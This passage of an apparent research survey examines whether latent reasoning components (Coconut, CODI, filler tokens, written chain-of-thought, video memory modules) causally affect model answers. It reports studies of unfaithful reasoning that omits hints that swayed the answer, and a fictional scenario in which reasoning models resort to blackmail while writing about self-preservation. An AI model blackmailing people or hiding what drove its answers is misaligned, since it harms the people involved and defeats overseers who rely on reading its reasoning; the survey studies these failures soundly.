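The step size γₜ, which lies between 0 and 1, is large when a learned score favours the new output over what the state has accumulated. The weight of older outputs gradually decays. After 72 updates, InfiLoop solved 90.9%, while the Tiny Recursive Model had fallen to 58.1%. InfiLoop also kept every solution in the set from which the Tiny Recursive Model had lost 19.7%. Its best score was 97.9%, and it continued to improve beyond 20,000 effective steps.

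Late loops are clearly useful here, but they may not be continuing one line of reasoning. Ren and Liu concluded that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model gains from extra segments mainly because they give it more guesses, and a network that keeps correct solutions while it continues to search could improve the same way. Swapping states between puzzles before a late solution appears would help show whether InfiLoop is building on its earlier work or making a fresh attempt.

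## Continuous thoughts in Coconut and CODI

A looped model does its extra work before it predicts each word. Coconut and CODI instead train an ordinary language model to use a few extra positions between the question and the answer. Continuous thoughts fill these positions in place of written reasoning and are designed to carry the reasoning.

### How Coconut replaces written steps

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Where an ordinary language model would take the embedding of its chosen word (the vector that represents it) as the next input, Coconut uses its last hidden state. If the thoughts start after position i, the model's inputs up to position t are

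e(x₁), e(x₂), …, e(xᵢ), hᵢ, hᵢ₊₁, …, hₜ₋₁

where e(x) is the embedding of word x and h is a hidden state from the last layer. After a fixed number of thoughts, the model goes back to words and gives its answer. Each thought is computed from the one before, so every extra thought sends the result through all the layers again.

Training data contains no examples of what a thought should look like, so Hao and colleagues train the model in stages. It first learns to write out its reasoning in full. At stage k, thoughts replace the first k written steps, and the model learns to predict the remaining steps and the answer. By the last stage, no written steps are left. The loss covers only the text after the thoughts, so training rewards a thought for helping to predict that text, whether or not the thought matches the step it replaced.

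On GSM8K, Coconut did better than direct answering only when it was trained with the curriculum. A GPT-2 model that started directly at the last stage scored 14.4%, compared with 16.5% for a model trained to answer directly. With the curriculum and six continuous thoughts, Coconut scored 34.1%. A model trained to write out its reasoning scored 42.9%.

### How CODI distils written reasoning

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, replace the curriculum with distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. Here the same model plays both parts. As the teacher, it learns to write out the reasoning and the answer. As the student, it produces six thoughts and then the answer. Training minimises

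L = α·L_teacher + β·L_student + γ·(1/M) Σ |h_teacher − h_student|

The first two terms are ordinary word-prediction losses. The third compares the hidden states of teacher and student in each of the M layers, but only at the colon in "The answer is:". The teacher's state there reflects the written steps before it, and the student has to reach a similar state using only its thoughts. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes the aim as getting the thoughts to inherit the step-by-step structure of written reasoning.

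With GPT-2, CODI scored 43.7% on GSM8K, almost the same as the 44.1% that Shen and colleagues measured for written reasoning. Dropping the third term reduced CODI's score to 24.5%. Shen and colleagues also left the last written step out of the teacher's text, because it contains the answer and the teacher could copy it. Putting that step back reduced the score to 31.7%.

### Claims of parallel search and a scratchpad

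Hao and colleagues argue that a continuous thought can represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a written step commits the model to one. They tested this on ProsQA, a set of logic questions. Each question lists statements that link invented concepts, such as "grimpus" and "rorpus". The statements form a graph, and the model has to find the chain that leads to the right target. The researchers interrupted Coconut after one or two thoughts, made it continue in words, and recorded the probability of each possible next concept.

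In one example, the most likely concept after the first thought had a probability of only 0.33. After the second thought, the model assigned a probability of 0.87 to a concept on a different branch. Hao and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, which explores every branch of a graph one level at a time.

CODI's thoughts are claimed to work as a scratchpad for intermediate values. Shen and colleagues used the model's word embeddings to find the words closest to each thought. Among correctly answered problems with one intermediate result, that result was in the top five words 97.1% of the time. The match rate was 75.0% for those with three intermediate results. Thoughts that decoded to numbers alternated with thoughts that decoded to nothing meaningful.

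The decoded numbers don't seem to account for all of CODI's performance. When Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write out only such numbers before answering, it scored 34.0%, compared with CODI's 43.7%. The thoughts may encode more than these numbers, or CODI may have gained from also learning to write full solutions.

### The same patterns without feedback

A pattern like this is evidence for continuous thoughts only if models without them lack it. Aswal and colleagues therefore trained two matched controls from the same GPT-2 model:

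- The no-feedback control keeps Coconut's thought positions and curriculum, but each position receives a learned vector that is the same for every question. The model can still compute at these positions, but it can't feed the result of one into the next.
- The disturbed-curriculum control keeps the feedback. At each training step, it has a 30% chance of practising a stage other than the current one.

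On the graph questions, the no-feedback control showed the supposed signs of search at least as clearly as Coconut. Coconut's top-ranked concept was correct in 65.1% of cases after one thought and 92.9% after four, compared with 64.9% and 97.3% for the control. In both models, the probabilities were first spread over several concepts and then narrowed by about the same amount. In the disturbed-curriculum control, which does have feedback, the share of correct top-ranked concepts fell from 90.7% to 70.9%.

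The rise may come partly from the test, because each thought after the first also moves the test one level deeper into the graph, and Hao and colleagues had found that models judge concepts near the end of a chain more accurately. At the first level, where Aswal and colleagues tested Coconut both with no thoughts and with one, its score rose only from 63.8% to 65.1%.

The scratchpad pattern wasn't specific to CODI either. On arithmetic, 41.5% of CODI's thoughts decoded to a correct intermediate value, compared with 62.1% for the no-feedback control, which was the least accurate of the four models with thought positions. Even a model trained only on written reasoning reached 28.2% when Aswal and colleagues forced it to use thought positions, and its correct values were concentrated at every other position, much as CODI's were.

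Aswal and colleagues also found that the order of the decoded values rarely matched the order of the written steps. This part of the test puts CODI at a disadvantage, because a model that stores a value at every other position puts its second value in the third thought, which the test counts as a mismatch. The comparison with the controls and a repeat with a larger model, Llama-3.2-1B, are stronger evidence. In the larger model, CODI's regular alternation disappeared, although the model still depended on its thoughts.

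### Removing the thoughts

Aswal and colleagues then removed the thoughts from the trained GPT-2 models, so that each model went straight from the question to its output.

| Model | Graph questions, with thoughts | Graph questions, thoughts removed | Arithmetic, with thoughts | Arithmetic, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| No-feedback control | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
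| Disturbed-curriculum control | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

The trained Coconut and CODI models can answer graph questions without their continuous thoughts. A search carried out in Coconut's thoughts therefore can't explain its 98% accuracy on these questions, whatever the thoughts represent, unless another part of the network does the same job when they are removed. On arithmetic, Coconut loses nearly four-fifths of its accuracy without the thoughts.

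Only the disturbed-curriculum control did better at arithmetic without its thoughts. Removing them fixed 184 answers and spoiled 74. The control may have improved because it went back to writing out its reasoning, rather than because the thoughts had been hurting its performance. The first stage of the curriculum teaches the model to write out all its reasoning, and this control kept returning to earlier stages throughout training. Hao and colleagues report that a Coconut model given no thoughts can go back to writing every step. If this control did so too, the test compared silent reasoning with written reasoning. Its score of 39.1% without thoughts is close to the 41.9% of the model trained on written reasoning. With Llama-3.2-1B, removing the thoughts instead lowered the same control's score from 51.7% to 49.4%.

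Coconut's fall to 7.7% without its thoughts is probably also a poor measure of what the thoughts add. A model that Hao and colleagues trained to answer directly, with no thoughts, scored higher, at 16.5%. At the end of its training, Coconut always answered after six thoughts, so it had no recent training in answering without them.

### Why Aswal and colleagues call use graded

A model that performs well without its thoughts might still use them when they are there. To test this, Aswal and colleagues measured an indirect effect by activation patching. They copied some of the hidden states from the run on one question (the clean run) into the run on a partner question with a different answer (the corrupted run). The effect is

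IE = 1 − KL(clean ‖ patched) / KL(clean ‖ corrupted)

where KL measures how far the model's word probabilities are from those of the clean run, averaged over the words of its output. A value of 1 means that the patch fully restores the clean output, 0 means that it does nothing, and a negative value means that it makes the output less like the clean one. Dividing by the corrupted run's divergence puts different models and tasks on the same scale.

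The average divergences imply an effect of about 0.07 for all of Coconut's thoughts together on graph questions, compared with 0.90 for the words of the question. On arithmetic, the effect is about 0.69 for the thoughts and 0.52 for the question. Copying the thoughts from one arithmetic problem into the model's run on another can therefore move its output most of the way to the first problem's answer. This shows that the content of the thoughts affects the answer on arithmetic, but copying all six at once can't show whether they hold intermediate values, as a scratchpad would, or something close to the finished answer.

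A further test identified the directions within each thought to which the loss is most sensitive. Removing these directions reduced Coconut's arithmetic score from 35.7% to 9.2%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 34.6%. For CODI, removing the sensitive directions reduced the score from 41.8% to 35.7%, and removing random ones had almost no effect. On graph questions, removing the sensitive directions made no difference to Coconut, but making them 100 times stronger changed 34.4% of its answers, compared with 1.2% for random directions.

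Aswal and colleagues conclude that use is a matter of degree, so researchers should ask how strongly the thoughts affect the answer, and through which directions, rather than whether the model uses or bypasses them. This describes the difference between the two tasks well. The amplification result is weaker evidence of use on graph questions, because making the same directions 10 times stronger changed only 0.2% of answers, and a network can respond to a signal far stronger than any it receives in normal operation. "Vestigial" still seems a fair description of Coconut's thoughts on ordinary graph questions.

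### Swapping thoughts between questions

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, tried content substitution on four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They trained the models with Coconut and with written reasoning, then tested them on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. In each test, the model received the thoughts or written steps it had produced for a different question.

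Swapping in the written steps from another question reduced Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 62.8% to 43.4%, but swapping in the thoughts from another question left it at about 61%. The other three models showed the same contrast, and none lost more than 3.4 points when its thoughts were swapped. The thoughts had some effect, since swapping them changed between 8% and 23% of answers, but the swap corrected nearly as many answers as it spoiled.

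Zhang and colleagues conclude that the thoughts are placeholders and that the base model does the reasoning, but their choice of tasks limits this conclusion. They trained the models on ProntoQA, a set of artificial logic puzzles, while many of their exam questions depend more on recalled facts than on a chain of deductions. A model may not need its thoughts for such questions even if it needs them for the puzzles.

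### Six conditions on a chess model

In a chess study, Kshirsagar tests thoughts on the task the model was trained for. The model, Qwen3-14B, is a language model with 14 billion weights. It first learned to explain a position in five written sections and then give a move. A Coconut-style curriculum replaced the first two sections with four thoughts. Kshirsagar then applied reinforcement learning, which rewarded legal moves according to their quality and penalised illegal ones. Kshirsagar ran the model under six conditions, including an untouched baseline, both before and after reinforcement learning.

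| What fills the thought positions | Legal moves before reinforcement learning (100 boards) | After (100 boards) | After (1,000 boards) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48% | 58% | 56.7% |
| One average thought, the same for every board | 48% | 58% | 56.5% |
| Random vectors of the same size | 48% | 60% | 55.5% |
| Nothing; positions removed | 44% | 57% | 54.7% |
| Padding, to restore the original length | 39% | 53% | 46.1% |
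| Exact zeros | 1% | 9% | 11.3% |

The average thought and the random vectors contain nothing about the board, and neither made a detectable difference even with 1,000 boards. Removing the positions lowered the score by 2 points in the larger test, which is a small but probably real effect. These results suggest that the model gains slightly from having something in those positions, but doesn't depend on what it is. As with zeros, the damage from padding is weak evidence about the thoughts, because the model never had to process padding in training.

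Kshirsagar also found that thoughts from different boards had an average cosine similarity of 0.992, where 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction. In a vector with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, a small difference could still carry information about the board. But if the model relied on that difference, replacing every thought with the average should have hurt the model's performance.

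The ordering alone doesn't show whether thoughts do useful work. Kshirsagar compares the results with those of Switch, a latent-reasoning model for maths problems. On problems that Switch had solved using its latent steps, replacing the steps with random vectors lowered the score by 9.5 points, skipping them lowered it by 19, and replacing them with zeros lowered it by about 67. The order of severity was the same, but Switch's developers concluded that the steps do real work. The size of the loss under substitution matters more than the ranking, and in the chess model that loss was close to zero.

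The study is also small and unusual, which limits how well its results generalize to other models. Each version of the model comes from a single training run. The curriculum was meant to replace all five sections of analysis with thoughts, but Kshirsagar stopped it when replacing a third section reduced the share of legal moves to 19%, so the tested model still wrote three sections after its thoughts. It chose the best move only about 10% of the time, about as often as picking legal moves at random would. Thoughts could matter more in a model that had to do all its reasoning in them, or on a measure that requires looking several moves ahead.

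### Do the thoughts matter mainly in training?

Kshirsagar proposes that latent reasoning mainly shapes a model's weights during training, after which the model has little need to use its thoughts. The chess model made 38% legal moves before the curriculum and 48% after it. With the thoughts removed, it still made 44%, so most of the gain seems to have ended up in the weights. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of legal moves further without making the model depend on the content of its thoughts.

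A component could well work like this, much as a builder removes scaffolding once an arch can stand. But the figures fit another explanation equally well: the curriculum itself helps, and the model would have gained as much if the written sections had disappeared with nothing in their place. Telling these apart requires a model that goes through the same curriculum with no thoughts at any stage. Hao and colleagues had included one in their original experiments with GPT-2:

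| Training | Graph questions | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 76.7% | 16.5% |
| Curriculum, no thoughts | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Curriculum, learned filler vectors in place of thoughts | 96.6% | 24.1% |
| Coconut | 97.0% | 34.1% |

On graph questions, the curriculum without thoughts gives 18.8 of the 20.3 points of improvement over direct answers. The thoughts are therefore of little use even during training, and the improvement comes mostly from gradually removing the written steps. Hao and colleagues suggest that computing capacity may not limit models on this task.

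On arithmetic, by contrast, the curriculum alone adds 5.1 points, filler vectors add another 2.5, and feeding hidden states back adds a further 10. The trained model also depends on its thoughts, and copying them into another problem changes the answer. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that thoughts matter only in training. For Coconut on GPT-2, the thoughts help the model answer, though they may not act as a scratchpad.

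The advantage may not carry over to stronger base models. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained Coconut on the newer Qwen2.5 and scored 32.65% on GSM8K, slightly below the 34.11% of the same base model trained to answer directly. Results from Llama-3.2-1B models also suggest little advantage. Aswal and colleagues' Coconut model scored 33.2%, which fell to 12.1% when its thoughts were removed, but Shen and colleagues got 30.9% from a Llama model of the same size trained to answer directly. This comparison is rough because the two teams trained their models separately, but the pattern resembles that of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, in which the trained network depends heavily on a component that adds little to what a simpler design can do.

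CODI still has a clear lead on the same Llama model, scoring 55.6% in Shen and colleagues' experiments. They don't report a version with the distillation but no thoughts, so some of that lead could come from the distillation alone. With GPT-2, however, accuracy was highest with six thoughts and lower with fewer, which suggests the thoughts account for at least part of CODI's gain.

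## Written reasoning steps

Coconut and CODI replace written reasoning steps, which clearly help. GPT-2 did much better on GSM8K when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly, but that gain doesn't show how the steps help. They are designed to carry information, so that the model writes down an intermediate result and the answer depends on what it wrote. Each written word also gives the model one more position in which to compute, so the text might help even if its content didn't matter. If the steps only supply extra positions, they are a repurposed component. The model may also have already reached its answer, in which case steps that only explain it are vestigial. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to oversee a model by reading its reasoning.

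### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the text

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, devised four tests and applied them to a model with 175 billion weights on eight sets of multiple-choice questions:

- Early answering: cut the reasoning off after each sentence and ask for the answer at once. If the answer has stopped changing, the remaining sentences probably came after the decision.
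- Adding mistakes: have another model put an error into one sentence, then let the original model continue from there. If the answer changes, the model was probably not ignoring its text.
- Paraphrasing: have a model that can't see the question reword the beginning of the reasoning. If accuracy falls, the exact wording may have carried hidden information.
- Filler tokens: replace the reasoning with rows of dots. If accuracy holds up, the model needed only the extra positions.

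In one question, 30% of "Huhulians" own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly answered 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning, it then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

Early answering is a form of ablation, so it can't show whether a model follows its written reasoning when it could have answered without it. Adding a mistake can show this because it is a content substitution, which changes what the reasoning says instead of removing it.

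On three sets of school science questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time, but on algebra word problems it did so more than 60% of the time. How much the answers depended on the reasoning did not predict how much the reasoning improved accuracy. A set of logic questions had the second-highest dependence, yet reasoning raised accuracy on it only from 42% to 43%. Paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference to accuracy, and filler text gave no improvement over answering directly.

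Lanham and colleagues also found that on seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion weights changed its answer after reasoning more often than the largest model did. They concluded that more capable models often reason less faithfully. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) examines whether this holds outside one family of models. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) reports that the 2024 paper found the measure closely tracks accuracy after correcting for models' preferences for particular answer options. The size trend may therefore reflect which questions a model can already answer more than it reflects honesty.

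The effect of editing a reasoning step also depends on whether the model continues writing after the edit. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that a model given a finished chain of reasoning tends to give the answer stated in it. Corrupting a step in the middle then makes that step look unimportant, even if the model needed it while writing the chain. When two Qwen 2.5 models were stopped after the first step of their own reasoning on GSM8K, they could give fewer than 5% of the answers they would eventually get right.

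### Reasoning after the answer has settled

The models in those early tests wrote about four sentences per question. Reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before answering, can produce thousands of words, and much of that text may come after the model has decided on its answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) measures this by tracking when a model's answer changes and how much it writes after deciding.

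*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to read the final answer from the internal states of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy questions that mostly require recall, the probes could do this long before the text revealed the answer. Using the probes to decide when to stop the model cut up to 80% of the text on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, with similar accuracy. Much of the written reasoning was therefore unnecessary for the answer on the easier questions, but the models still needed most of it on the harder ones.

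*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tests the text before and after the point where the answer settles. Changing numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning did much more damage before that point than after it. After that point, the model often questioned or rechecked its answer, but these steps had little or no influence on the result.

A written check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged, even if the model would have changed its answer had it found one. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't show that the check was a pretence. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking occurs almost exclusively in responses where their probes detect large shifts in the model's answer, so at least some backtracking seems to reflect real uncertainty. To find out whether a check works, one would have to insert an error before it and see whether the model catches the error.

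### Resampling from a single sentence

A reasoning model chooses its words partly at random, so it can reach different answers to the same question. If its answer changes after an edit, that may be chance. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, deal with this by comparing many continuations. To measure the effect of sentence S, they:

1. keep everything before S and let the model continue 100 times, writing a new sentence T in place of S;
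2. keep S as well and let the model continue another 100 times;
3. discard the continuations from the first set in which T means much the same as S;
4. compare the answers in the two sets.

The importance of S is then

KL(p(answer | T in place of S) ‖ p(answer | S))

which is zero if replacing S makes no difference to how often the model gives each answer. Because the model writes all the replacements itself, they fit the preceding text better than most handwritten edits would.

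In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first wrote that five digits of four bits each make 20, which overlooks the leading zero. The chance of a correct final answer fell from sentence to sentence until sentence 13, which introduced a plan to convert the number to decimal. After that, the model usually reached the right answer, 19. Forcing the model to answer immediately after sentence 13 doesn't reveal that sentence's importance, because the model hasn't yet carried out the plan.

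The same thing happened across the 20 solutions that Bogdan and colleagues studied. Calculations appeared to matter most with forced answers, but planning and backtracking had larger effects with resampling, since a plan often determines which calculations follow. One model with 14 billion weights produced all the solutions, on ten maths problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time, so we can't infer from them how common such pivotal sentences are on problems a model finds easy.

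A model may also restate an idea after someone removes it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the text. They tested this in a fictional scenario where four reasoning models sometimes resort to blackmail. The models wrote sentences about preserving themselves that look like a motive, but removing them hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail (KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). Removing sentences in which the models planned the blackmail had a larger effect. The written statements about self-preservation were therefore not what led the models to blackmail, although a similar concern could still influence them without appearing in the text.

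Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail into a model's reasoning. Handwritten sentences had much smaller effects than ones the model might have written itself. Tests that insert artificial mistakes may therefore underestimate how much a model depends on its own reasoning.

### Filler tokens that help

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that a transformer can learn to use the extra positions that filler provides. The failure of filler in 2023 had seemed to rule out the idea that reasoning helps by providing such positions. In one of the paper's tasks, 3SUM, the model gets a list of numbers such as 01, 10, 73 and 27, and has to decide whether any three of them have digits that add up to a multiple of 10 in each place. Here 10, 73 and 27 do, because the digits in each place add up to 10.

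In one constructed task, a model must determine whether any three of the given numbers make a required sum. A small transformer with 34 million weights failed when it answered immediately, but scored 100% when a row of dots came before the answer. With dots, it scored 94% on a second constructed task. Although the dots contain no information, the model can store intermediate results in its internal states at those positions. At each dot, it can add one pair of numbers, and a later layer can check whether a third number completes the sum.

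The model learned to use the dots only from special training data. Pfau and colleagues trained it on examples containing dots, mixed with written solutions whose steps didn't depend on one another, so the model could do them in parallel. When each written step depended on earlier results, as in most human reasoning, the model did not learn to use the dots.

Newer language models can use filler without such training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) gave models a problem followed by a count such as "1 2 3" and asked them to answer immediately. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) tested large open models on several tasks, including chains of equations.

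| Model | Task | No filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Easy competition maths | 45.2% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Easy competition maths | 20.2% | 20.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Arithmetic | 46.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Arithmetic | 53.2% | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Systems of equations | 31.1% | 61.0% |
| Kimi K2 | Systems of equations | 18.4% | 36.4% |

Filler doesn't help every model, and it can do harm. Where filler does help, written reasoning can help much more. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems when it could reason in words, so filler provided only about an eighth of the gain from written reasoning. With a longer count of 3,000 numbers, accuracy was only 50.2%.

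Brauer and colleagues also tested whether the internal states at the filler dots matter. They took pairs of equation problems that differed in one intermediate value and copied the states at the dots from one problem, the donor, into the other. This changed the answer in 34.7% of pairs. The model gave the donor problem's exact answer in only 6.4%, but that answer typically rose from 236th to 15th in the model's ranking. The states therefore carry information that the model uses, although the copied states usually can't override everything else it has computed.

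With filler, the intermediate results appear in the same order of layers as when the model answers immediately, but are spread over more positions. In written reasoning, each result appears just before the model writes it down. Brauer and colleagues compared the two methods on one task and don't claim the comparison proves that the methods are different algorithms.

### Planting a hint

Hint tests measure whether the text reports what affected the answer, whereas the tests so far measure whether the text itself affects the answer. Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023 by adding biasing features to prompts, and found that models' explanations didn't mention those features. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the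 time.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answers a multiple-choice question first without a hint, then with a hint towards a particular wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, a judge model checks whether the written reasoning acknowledges relying on the hint.

Across 10,276 such switches, the models acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier figure. The increase doesn't mean the model became more honest, because Young's hints were more explicit and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. A second classifier put the overall rate for the same responses at 82.6%, and for one model the two classifiers gave rates of 68.3% and 98.9%.

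The acknowledgement rate also depended on the kind of hint. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, but only 35.5% of hints saying that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation. The second kind changed only about 11% of answers. Young ran no control with a neutral sentence in place of the hint, so some of these changes may have happened by chance, leaving the model with no influence to acknowledge.

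### Why use and faithful reporting come apart

Macar and colleagues show that written reasoning can influence a model's answer while omitting the real reason for it. They gave a model questions with a professor's hint and selected reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They then removed the hint from the prompt, inserted the first part of this reasoning, and let the model continue 100 times. The more of the reasoning they inserted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer.

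Transplanting the hinted reasoning measures an indirect effect, because the hint can then affect the answer only through the text. Any reasoning that ends in a given answer will tend to lead there again, so the transplant alone doesn't prove that the hint shaped the reasoning. But the researchers had chosen questions on which the hint made its answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, was also 30% less common in hinted reasoning. The researchers call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint biases many small choices about what to recall and when to reconsider.

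A written reasoning step can also be accurate without affecting the answer. Suppose a model recalls that Canberra is the capital of Australia and writes, "I know this from memory." The sentence is accurate, but deleting it wouldn't change the answer. An explanation that scores low on a causal test may therefore still be true, and one that scores high may be incomplete. Reasoning that doesn't mention a hint isn't necessarily unfaithful either, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues.

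### Tasks too hard for a single pass

If a model can't solve a problem in a single pass through its layers, it has to do part of the work in its written reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites Emmons and colleagues, among others, for the observation that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. A model's need for the text is good evidence that it uses the text, but weaker evidence that the text reports everything that influenced the answer.

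There is a theoretical reason to expect such problems. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces a word. Pfau and colleagues explain that filler adds room for parallel work but doesn't remove this limit. Written steps can remove it, because each word goes back in at the first layer. Following a long series of swaps is a standard example of a task that benefits from written steps. But the theory concerns inputs of unlimited length, so only an experiment can show how many swaps a particular model can follow without them.

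Xin ran this experiment with four letters in four boxes and up to 24 swaps. Without written steps, the 12 models competent at the task averaged 4.1% on problems with four or more swaps, the accuracy expected from guessing. With written steps, the larger Qwen3 model, which has 14 billion weights, solved nearly all of these problems.

Xin then changed the contents of the boxes at one step in the text and let the model continue. The swaps determine every later state, so a model that relies on the text should give one specific wrong answer. The two 14-billion-weight versions of Qwen3 gave that answer 97% and 100% of the time. No model returned to the true sequence more than 6% of the time. This is strong evidence that the models rely on the text for the state of the boxes, because a model that the change had only disrupted would rarely produce the predicted answer.

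Larger models followed the edits more often, the reverse of the trend Lanham and colleagues found. The two results are compatible because a large model could answer many of the older study's questions without reasoning, while none of Xin's models could follow four swaps without writing. Xin's format also encourages models to rely on the written steps, since each line contains everything the model needs for the next. The Qwen3 models ran with extended thinking turned off, so a model that habitually rechecks its work might repair more of the errors.

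Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested more ordinary tasks. They took problems that Gemma-2-9B had solved correctly, inserted an error into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The table shows how often the model then reached a wrong final answer.

| Task | Error in a number or operation | Error in an argument |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.9% | 6.5% |
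| BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks | 64.5% (arithmetic only) | 40.9% |

Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation their analysis explains to the difficulty of the task, and only 0.8% to the type of error. The second figure probably understates the effect of error type, because on the arithmetic part of BIG-Bench Hard, errors in an argument spoiled at most 24.2% of answers, compared with 64.5% for numerical errors. Training matters too, since a DeepSeek model trained to reason carried fewer errors through to its answers.

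They also conclude that the model ignores its reasoning on easy tasks. The low figures for GSM8K don't establish this, because the model can still see the question and can write the correct calculation after the false step. The Qwen 2.5 models rarely had the answer to a GSM8K problem after one step. This suggests that a model can need its written reasoning as a whole and still recover from an error in any one part of it.

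Models also differ in which tasks are too hard for them to do in a single pass. Opus 4.5 solved nearly half of Greenblatt's competition problems without writing any steps, and filler raised the share further. A test of whether a model needs written steps therefore has to be repeated for each new model, with filler as a control. Even a model that must write out its calculation can leave out why it chose that calculation, as the models nudged by a professor's opinion did.

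## Memory modules in video models, agents and Titans

A language model can reread its written reasoning as long as the text stays in its input. Video models, robots and long-running agents soon have more history than they can process at once, so designers give them a memory. This design assumes that the right memory helps more than a wrong one. Switching the memory off can't test that assumption, because it only compares having a memory with having none.

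### How much of the gain survives a substitute

Tiwari and colleagues measure how much of a video memory's benefit remains after they swap its content. Let S(v) be the model's score when it reads content v, and S₀ its score when it reads no memory content. The benefit of the memory is

B = S(correct) − S₀

and the recovery of a substitute v is the share of this benefit that it preserves:

ρ(v) = (S(v) − S₀) / (S(correct) − S₀)

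Suppose a model scores 40 without memory, 60 with the correct memory and 55 with a memory from an unrelated video. The correct memory adds 20 points and the substitute adds 15, or 75% of the benefit. The remaining 25% is the content specificity measured with this substitute. If the score is an error, where lower is better, both differences change sign and the ratio works the same way.

The answer depends on what information the substitute removes, so Tiwari and colleagues use a ladder of them:

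- The correct memory is the one the model would normally read.
- A wrong but valid memory is a real one from another scene, place or object.
- An identity-free memory resembles a real one but contains nothing about the test video. An average of training memories is one example.
- Zeros remove the content altogether.

If an identity-free memory recovers most of the benefit, the model gains little from recalling the particular event.

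### World models that gain from an average memory

A world model predicts how a scene will change. Tiwari and colleagues froze the weights of DINO-WM, a world model that predicts frames as vectors instead of images, and trained a small memory for it. The memory stores vectors from earlier frames and returns some of them when the camera comes back to the same place. The error is the distance between the model's prediction for the return visit and the vectors from the first visit.

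On Ego-Exo4D, a collection of videos of people at skilled activities such as cooking and sports, the correct memory reduced this error from 0.851 to 0.456. The substitutes recovered these shares of the benefit:

| What the model reads | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Zeros | 0% |
| Random vector | 1% |
| One vector trained to reduce the error | 40% |
| Real memory from another scene | 93% |
| Average of training memories | 100% |

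The average also recovered the full benefit on 7-Scenes, where the training and test scenes differed. On a third dataset, TUM RGB-D, it recovered 70% of the benefit, but the test set has only two recordings and the uncertainty interval runs from 59% to 94%.

Tiwari and colleagues tested whether the scenes in Ego-Exo4D look so alike that any memory would work. They trained separate memories on visually distinctive activities, such as making sushi, and on more generic ones, such as basketball. The gap between correct and wrong memories was about equally small in both groups. A second world model, V-JEPA 2, gave a similar result. The correct memory reduced its error from 0.1312 to 0.0442, and a wrong one reduced it to 0.0455.

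The average is a single vector, the same for every video and every moment, so the memory's benefit on Ego-Exo4D doesn't depend on retrieval. Similarly, the LoRA adapters that Gröger and colleagues tested kept most of their benefit when they added only a constant. The specially trained vector did worse, but it may have been too weak. In a smaller diagnostic run, it changed the model's state by only about a quarter as much as a real memory did. Its worse result therefore doesn't show that the model needs a memory that varies.

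### Repair of the current representation

Tiwari and colleagues propose that the memory repairs the model's current representation. A typical memory moves the model's internal state towards one that gives better predictions, without supplying any information about the earlier visit.

They tested the idea with a dose-response experiment, moving the average memory step by step away from all the memories the model had seen in training. They measured distance as 1 minus the cosine similarity to the nearest training memory. Recovery fell from 102% at a distance of 0.002 to 1% at a distance of 0.97. The memory has a gate that can reduce its influence, but the gate was still fully open when recovery had fallen to 32%, so a closing gate doesn't explain the early decline.

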